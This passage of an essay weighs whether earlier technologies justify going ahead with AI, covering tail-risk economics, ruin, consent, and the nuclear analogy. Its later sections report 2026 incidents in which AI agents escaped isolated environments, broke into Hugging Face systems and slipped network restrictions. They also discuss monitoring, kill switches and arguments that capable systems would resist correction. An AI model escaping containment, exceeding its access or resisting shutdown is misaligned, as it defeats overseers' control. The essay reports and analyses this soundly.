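Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, replied that losing almost everything is extremely bad, but not infinitely so. If the value of the last bit of consumption is limited, the loss is no longer infinite, even with a fat tail. He also compared two distributions that both gave about a 10% chance of more than 4.5°C of warming. One gave a 1.7% chance of at least 20°C and the other a 0.0045% chance, and he knew of no data that could show which was right.

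Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, pointed out that on Weitzman's assumptions, people should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid, however small the chance of it hitting the earth. He looked at past collapses in consumption and found that their tail did not seem fat enough for Weitzman's theorem to apply. He also noted that the theorem does not include policies. If nothing can prevent the worst outcomes, they may make no difference to the choice.

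Weitzman had anticipated part of this, writing that one can easily replace infinity with a large number, but the answer will still depend on limits that nobody understands. Millner (2012) added that some ways of combining people's preferences make a catastrophe infinitely bad for society even if it is not so for any individual. Nordhaus seems right that the theorem cannot justify unlimited spending, and Weitzman seems right that it undermines confidence in a precise answer. They ended up fairly close on method. Weitzman wanted to judge case by case whether the theorem applies, and Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, found no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis is appropriate.

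### Repeated exposure to ruin

Averages can also mislead when people take the same risk repeatedly. Suppose a gambler bets everything each time, with a 90% chance of a 50% gain and a 10% chance of losing it all. Each bet multiplies the expected value of the gambler's money by 1.35. After 20 bets, the expected value is about 400 times the original stake, but the gambler has an 88% chance of having lost everything.

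In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014), Taleb, Read and colleagues base their version of the principle on the problem of ruin, a loss from which nobody can recover. Someone who keeps taking even a tiny risk of ruin will eventually be ruined. Taking a one-in-10,000 risk 10,000 times, for example, gives a 63% chance of ruin. They conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as though ruin were inevitable, and that no benefit can justify taking such a risk.

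They limit this rule to harm that could spread through the whole system, so it does not cover car crashes. It also does not cover small-scale nuclear power, because the accidents are local, but they would apply it to nuclear power on a very large scale. They apply it to genetically modified crops, which can spread and crossbreed with wild plants.

People who agree that ruin deserves special treatment can still disagree about which technologies threaten it. Weitzman, for example, disagreed with Taleb and colleagues about genetically modified crops. He argued that natural selection has already tested countless mutations, so an artificial gene is unlikely to outcompete wild ones. Taleb and colleagues replied to similar arguments that evolution tests small changes locally over long periods, while farmers can plant a new crop across whole continents within years.

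Ruin is inevitable only if the risk does not shrink fast enough. If a technology carries a 1% risk of ruin in its first year and the risk halves every year after that, the total risk is about 2%, however long people use it. That may still be far too high, but people can compare it with the alternatives.

Refusing a technology can also carry a risk of ruin. If every option has some chance of an infinite loss, all of them have the same infinite expected loss, so expected loss cannot be used to rank them. Suppose a society faces a 0.1% risk of ruin each year from engineered diseases, and a new technology would remove that risk but carries a single 1% risk of ruin. Over ten years the two risks are about equal, but over a century refusing the technology is more than nine times as likely to end in ruin.

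Taleb and colleagues distrust arguments for accepting one dangerous technology to escape another problem, which they compare to playing Russian roulette to get out of poverty. They would rather stop whatever is causing the original danger. This is good advice if people can stop it, but nobody can erase the knowledge of how to engineer a disease. Their case is stronger for natural dangers, because the long survival of life on earth suggests that the yearly risk from nature is very small.

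Weitzman raised a similar problem when he asked whether his theorem might "freeze all progress if taken too literally", and how to compare the tail risks of climate change with those of proposed remedies such as nuclear power. He wrote that he did not know the full answers. It also matters what one is waiting to do. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020) criticises scientists who wanted more evidence before acting against COVID-19, where waiting meant leaving people exposed to the danger.

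### Who bears the risk, and did they agree to it?

Expected value adds up gains and losses regardless of who gets them. Suppose one town receives all the benefits of the ten-year technology, and another would suffer all the harm. Going ahead with the option to withdraw is still worth 74 in total, made up of 80 for the first town and −6 for the second. The first town could pay the second 6 in advance, and neither would be worse off on average, but the calculation doesn't require this, and if the harm is death, no payment can compensate the victims.

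The decision also depends on who bears the harm. If a company receives all the benefits but bears only a quarter of the first-year loss, it will go ahead without study unless L exceeds 160, although society would do better to wait once L exceeds 40. Acemoglu and Lensman likewise find that companies adopt a technology too quickly if they bear only part of the damage. Companies may even start with the most harmful uses if these are profitable, as spreading disinformation might be for a social media platform. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, taxes equal to the expected harm to others would correct this. Regulators who cannot set a different tax for each sector can still improve matters by temporarily keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors.

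People also care whether they chose a risk. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr compared the accident rates and benefits of various activities, and estimated that people accept roughly a thousand times more risk from voluntary activities than from involuntary ones. Later researchers found that this figure depended heavily on how one handled the data, but the distinction is familiar. Airmail pilots knew their work was dangerous and could refuse it, as they did in their 1919 strike, but a child breathing exhaust from leaded petrol had no such choice.

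Requiring everyone's consent would prevent almost anything, since anyone who might be harmed could veto a road, factory or drug. Anyone who might be harmed by going without it could veto that decision too, so the requirement leads to the paralysis that Sunstein found in the strong precautionary principle. In 2003 the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a more workable standard. He argued that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Someone who both drives and walks might accept traffic on these terms, especially if drivers obey speed limits. The children killed on American streets in the 1920s had a much smaller share of the benefits.

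Voting is the usual substitute for individual consent, and Graubünden's referendums show that it can work when a technology's dangers stay mostly in one place. But no electorate includes everyone a spreading harm could reach, and people not yet born cannot vote.

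## Do the precedents settle anything about artificial intelligence?

The precedents of cars, aircraft and nuclear power support going ahead with AI only if AI resembles them in the respects that matter, which is premise 4 of the argument from precedent. Zuckerberg, LeCun and Gates mostly took this premise for granted in their remarks between 2016 and 2023. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have since given reasons for it.

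### AI as a normal technology

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, and they expect it to transform the economy, but over decades. Researchers must invent a method, companies must build products with it, people must learn to use them, and organisations and laws must adapt. A better model speeds up only the beginning of this process. Air traffic control, for example, still depends on technology from the middle of the last century, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

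Slow adoption would leave time to correct mistakes. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that benefits and risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed", so people have many chances to intervene between a new capability and its effects. They don't assume that AI will stop improving. Even if AI systems learned to improve their own design, they argue, many limits on their power would be external, such as what people allow them to control.

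They recommend resilience, in much the same sense as Wildavsky, partly because people are bad at predicting what a technology will do to society. Most observers did not expect chatbots to feed some users' delusions. Many thought AI would soon be used to manipulate elections, but this had not happened by the time of the essay. In 2021 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo predicted AI's abilities up to 2026 with surprising accuracy, but was mostly wrong about their social effects. Early critics of cars similarly foresaw collisions but not smog. A review of the essay in the online law journal Jotwell concludes that safety laws against catastrophes would currently aim at the wrong targets.

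Narayanan and Kapoor also think drastic measures could do harm. According to a summary of the essay, if governments allowed only a few trusted organisations to have powerful AI, power would become concentrated and a failure at one of them could affect everyone. On catastrophic risks, Narayanan concludes in his slides for a World Bank conference, "We have work to do but we're on track."

However, they describe their forecast as the median outcome and do not try to estimate probabilities. The choice between going ahead and waiting depends heavily on the worst outcomes, as the example of the ten-year technology showed. Someone could accept their whole account of the median and still think a 5% chance of disaster was too high.

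### Copies, agents and second attempts

The first argument against the analogy is that AI is harder to contain. Regulators could ground the 737 MAX because they knew where the aircraft were, but nobody can recall an AI model once its weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) are public. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, points out that nuclear technology requires rare materials and complicated plants, whereas AI models spread cheaply after release.

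AI systems called agents can also carry out tasks by themselves, using tools such as a web browser, and may take steps that nobody asked for. Testing one agent may not reveal what a group of them will do. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's in London, made this point in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* (2026), warning that agents working together could amplify a failure to respect boundaries and make it harder to stop.

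The most serious claim is that a sufficiently capable system would resist correction. A system pursuing a goal will usually do worse at it if people switch it off or give it a different goal, so it has a reason to stop them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that a superintelligent system with the wrong goals would disempower and wipe out humanity, either deliberately or as a side effect. If MIRI is right, AI is one of the dangers for which Bostrom said trial and error cannot work.

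In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compare MIRI's argument with a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, who believes that more technology can solve every material problem. They object that both treat the future of AI as predetermined and so push policy towards extremes. This is a fairer criticism of Andreessen than of MIRI, which assumes that people can still choose when it calls for an international "off switch".

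### What would each side have to show?

Supporters of the analogy would have to show that the worst harm from AI has a limit, and will still have one as the systems improve. Evidence of slow adoption is not enough, because a single group that wants to start an epidemic doesn't have to wait the decades that most companies take to reorganise around a technology. Supporters therefore need evidence that outside limits on AI hold against the most capable systems and the most dangerous users.

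Gardiner's version of precaution covers only realistic outcomes, so opponents would have to show a plausible route from the systems people are building to irreversible harm. They would also need a reason to think that smaller failures would not give enough warning. To justify a pause, they would have to show that the time would be useful, which depends on whether researchers can find the dangers by study and whether rivals would stop too.

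Makrehchi suggests tests that could help resolve this argument. One is whether AI systems materially improve their own training without human oversight. Another is whether audits and incident reports reliably reduce harm, or harm grows faster than oversight. Makrehchi is also somewhat reassured that societies eventually adapted to every earlier upheaval, from the printing press to nuclear weapons, although this evidence, too, comes only from societies that survived.

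### Gates changes his mind

Bill Gates compared AI to the car in 2023, but by August 2026 he no longer trusted the comparison. In *The choices we make about AI now are critical*, Gates (2026) warned that AI would be either the greatest equaliser ever invented or the worst source of injustice, and called for a plan.

In September Gates went much further, telling Ezra Klein of the *New York Times* that AI was the most dangerous thing humans had ever gone near and that it "makes nuclear weapons look like nothing", as Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *'A billion deaths'*. His main concern is misuse. He thinks a small group can now use AI to design a pathogen worse than smallpox, a task that once took the resources of a state. He considers this more urgent than the danger of AI systems escaping human control.

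Gates now rejects premise 4. His account of the car works only if people can survive the first crash and learn from it, and he no longer believes this about AI. He has not rejected the other premises or called for forgoing AI, and he complained that Anthropic's filters were too strict and diverted people with questions about cancer to weaker models.

He still uses the same precedents, but now to argue for regulating AI. According to *'The most dangerous thing'* (Constantin, 2026), he told Klein that drugs, aircraft and cars all face safety rules as well as lawsuits, and that it would be "insane" to let the AI industry regulate itself. He wants safeguards and monitoring in every model. People could still modify open models, but would have to run them on platforms where governments could check that the safeguards were in place. He argues that a kill switch would not be enough because authorities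 also need records of what people are doing with AI.

Gates already wanted new laws in 2023, so he has changed his mind more about the size of the danger than about the need for regulation. His warning gives little support to MIRI's position, since it is mostly about what people might do with AI. He thinks AI could help to cause a billion deaths, but that figure is not an estimate of how likely this is.

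### Reactors, weapons and the Baruch Plan

Gates compared AI with nuclear weapons, but people who argue from precedent usually mean nuclear power. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that the analogy "is not monolithic". Reactors, weapons and the early plans for international control are separate precedents that support different conclusions about AI.

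Nuclear reactors provide the most optimistic lessons. Researchers who study reactors recommend a strong regulator, incident reports and clear liability for accidents. Some also want AI developers to show in advance that certain risks are below a set threshold, as nuclear operators must. That puts the burden of proof on the developer, as strong versions of the precautionary principle do. Nuclear power, which some people cite as an argument against precaution, therefore already works under a fairly precautionary rule.

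The history of **nuclear weapons** is more informative about rivals than about safety. One study in the review argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. Several researchers propose tracking advanced computer chips as inspectors can track uranium. But chips are harder to detect because they aren't radioactive, and nuclear history has no real equivalent of a released AI model, which anyone can copy.

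The early plans for controlling nuclear technology mostly offer warnings for AI. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan to the United Nations, based on the Acheson and Lilienthal committee's idea of international control of atomic energy. According to one account in the review, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, which suggests that rivals will not accept an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. The philosopher Toby Ord concludes from Soviet spying on the American bomb project that secrets leak, so a developer should not put off safety work in the hope of having a long lead later. Still, the shock of the bomb made powerful people consider proposals that would normally have seemed naive.

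Hatz defends these comparisons by arguing that many of them do not require AI to be much like nuclear technology. Learning that a policy worked for uranium but would fail for software is also useful. This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it does not support premise 4, which requires a close resemblance.

### OpenAI's pause

Events at OpenAI in 2026 provide more direct evidence on whether people can correct AI's harms as they arise. In July, during internal security tests with reduced safeguards, OpenAI's models got out of their isolated environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (2026). OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Its response included pausing some training for two weeks and putting its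 largest planned training run on hold, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

On 20 September another agent got past its network restrictions, this time during training. It was meant to have access only to a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap and sent a question to a public chatbot. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) reports that the monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and staff stopped the run after two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. In its incident report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company admitted that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet.

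In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the new safeguards. Frontier models now train without an internet connection, and OpenAI continually has its strongest models try to break out so that engineers can find weaknesses. The company monitors everything its frontier models do in research, and a central system can stop their output within 35 seconds of an order. Models must pass a safety review before staff use them in ordinary work, and another before release.

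The table applies the five conditions for correction to the September incident. For comparison, it also applies them to the danger that worries Gates.

| Condition | September incident | Misuse of an openly released model |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | Within 15 minutes | Only if somebody monitors its use |
| Traceable | Yes, to a gap in the network restrictions | Difficult without records |
| Bounded | Yes, as it turned out | Disputed |
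| Correctable | Yes, within 11 days | Nobody can recall the copies |
| Power and motive | OpenAI had the power, and enough motive to stop | Nobody controls every copy |

### Is correction working, or is the margin shrinking?

OpenAI's response compares well with some of the precedents. It stopped training after an incident with no reported damage and published an account that its rivals could learn from, whereas the American regulator let the 737 MAX keep flying after its first crash. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published their own reports on the July incident. OpenAI wrote in August that the stricter rules had caused "great cost and delays" and that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work.

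Anthropic halted some training after one of its models took unauthorised actions in a British government security test, according to Osmonbekov. In late September OpenAI held back a new model that had fallen short in safety tests. Baronchelli approved, saying nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Isolation, restricted access and monitoring are the kind of outside limits that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

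The same events can support a more worrying reading. In August OpenAI wrote that it had designed its new controls so that a single breach would not give a model access to the internet. A month later an agent reached the internet through a gap. OpenAI had also told staff to pause any activity that set off a top-priority alert unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. If that rule applied on 20 September, staff missed the deadline by about two hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the kill switch had failed. The new 35-second limit starts only when somebody gives the order, so it does not shorten the time people take to decide.

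Other incidents took much longer to become public. In late September, OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several cases from the summer in which its agents had exceeded their instructions on US government websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The agents do not appear to have disclosed any non-public information.

Meanwhile, AI systems were becoming more capable. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that its Astra model was the first to reach the company's highest level of cybersecurity risk. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

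Lessons from one generation of AI may also be less useful for the next. Boeing and Douglas could use what investigators had learned from the Comet because metal fatigue works the same way in every aircraft. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) explains that safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. OpenAI also expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. If the models providing protection share a weakness with the models they protect, several layers of protection could fail together.

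Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the risks of AI come from its deployment, but both escapes happened before release. They could reply that an agent with access to a company's network is already in use, whatever the company calls it. In that case, the limits have to apply during development, and the speed of development matters more than they suggest. They also write in their guide that controlling AI without first giving it the right goals is not "particularly hard", whereas OpenAI concluded from the July incident that isolation alone could not contain its most capable models.

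Both readings can be partly right, because OpenAI may be getting faster at stopping its models while the models get better at finding ways out. The events of 2026 are good evidence that a company can correct a failure on its own computers when it notices it and is willing to stop. None of the incidents came close to testing whether there is a limit to how bad a failure could get, so they are weak evidence on that question. Later incidents will be more informative if they show whether the new barriers hold and whether OpenAI or outsiders notice failures first.

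The condition of power and motive is the least secure. OpenAI promises to halt development at its highest risk level, but the framework containing that promise is voluntary in the United States, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). European law requires the largest developers to have such a policy. Fazl Barez, who works on AI governance at Oxford, welcomed OpenAI's decision to hold back the new model but told the Science Media Centre that such choices should not depend on a company's voluntary process alone. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have called for a slowdown, but President Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again. The company's September pause did not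 bind its competitors.
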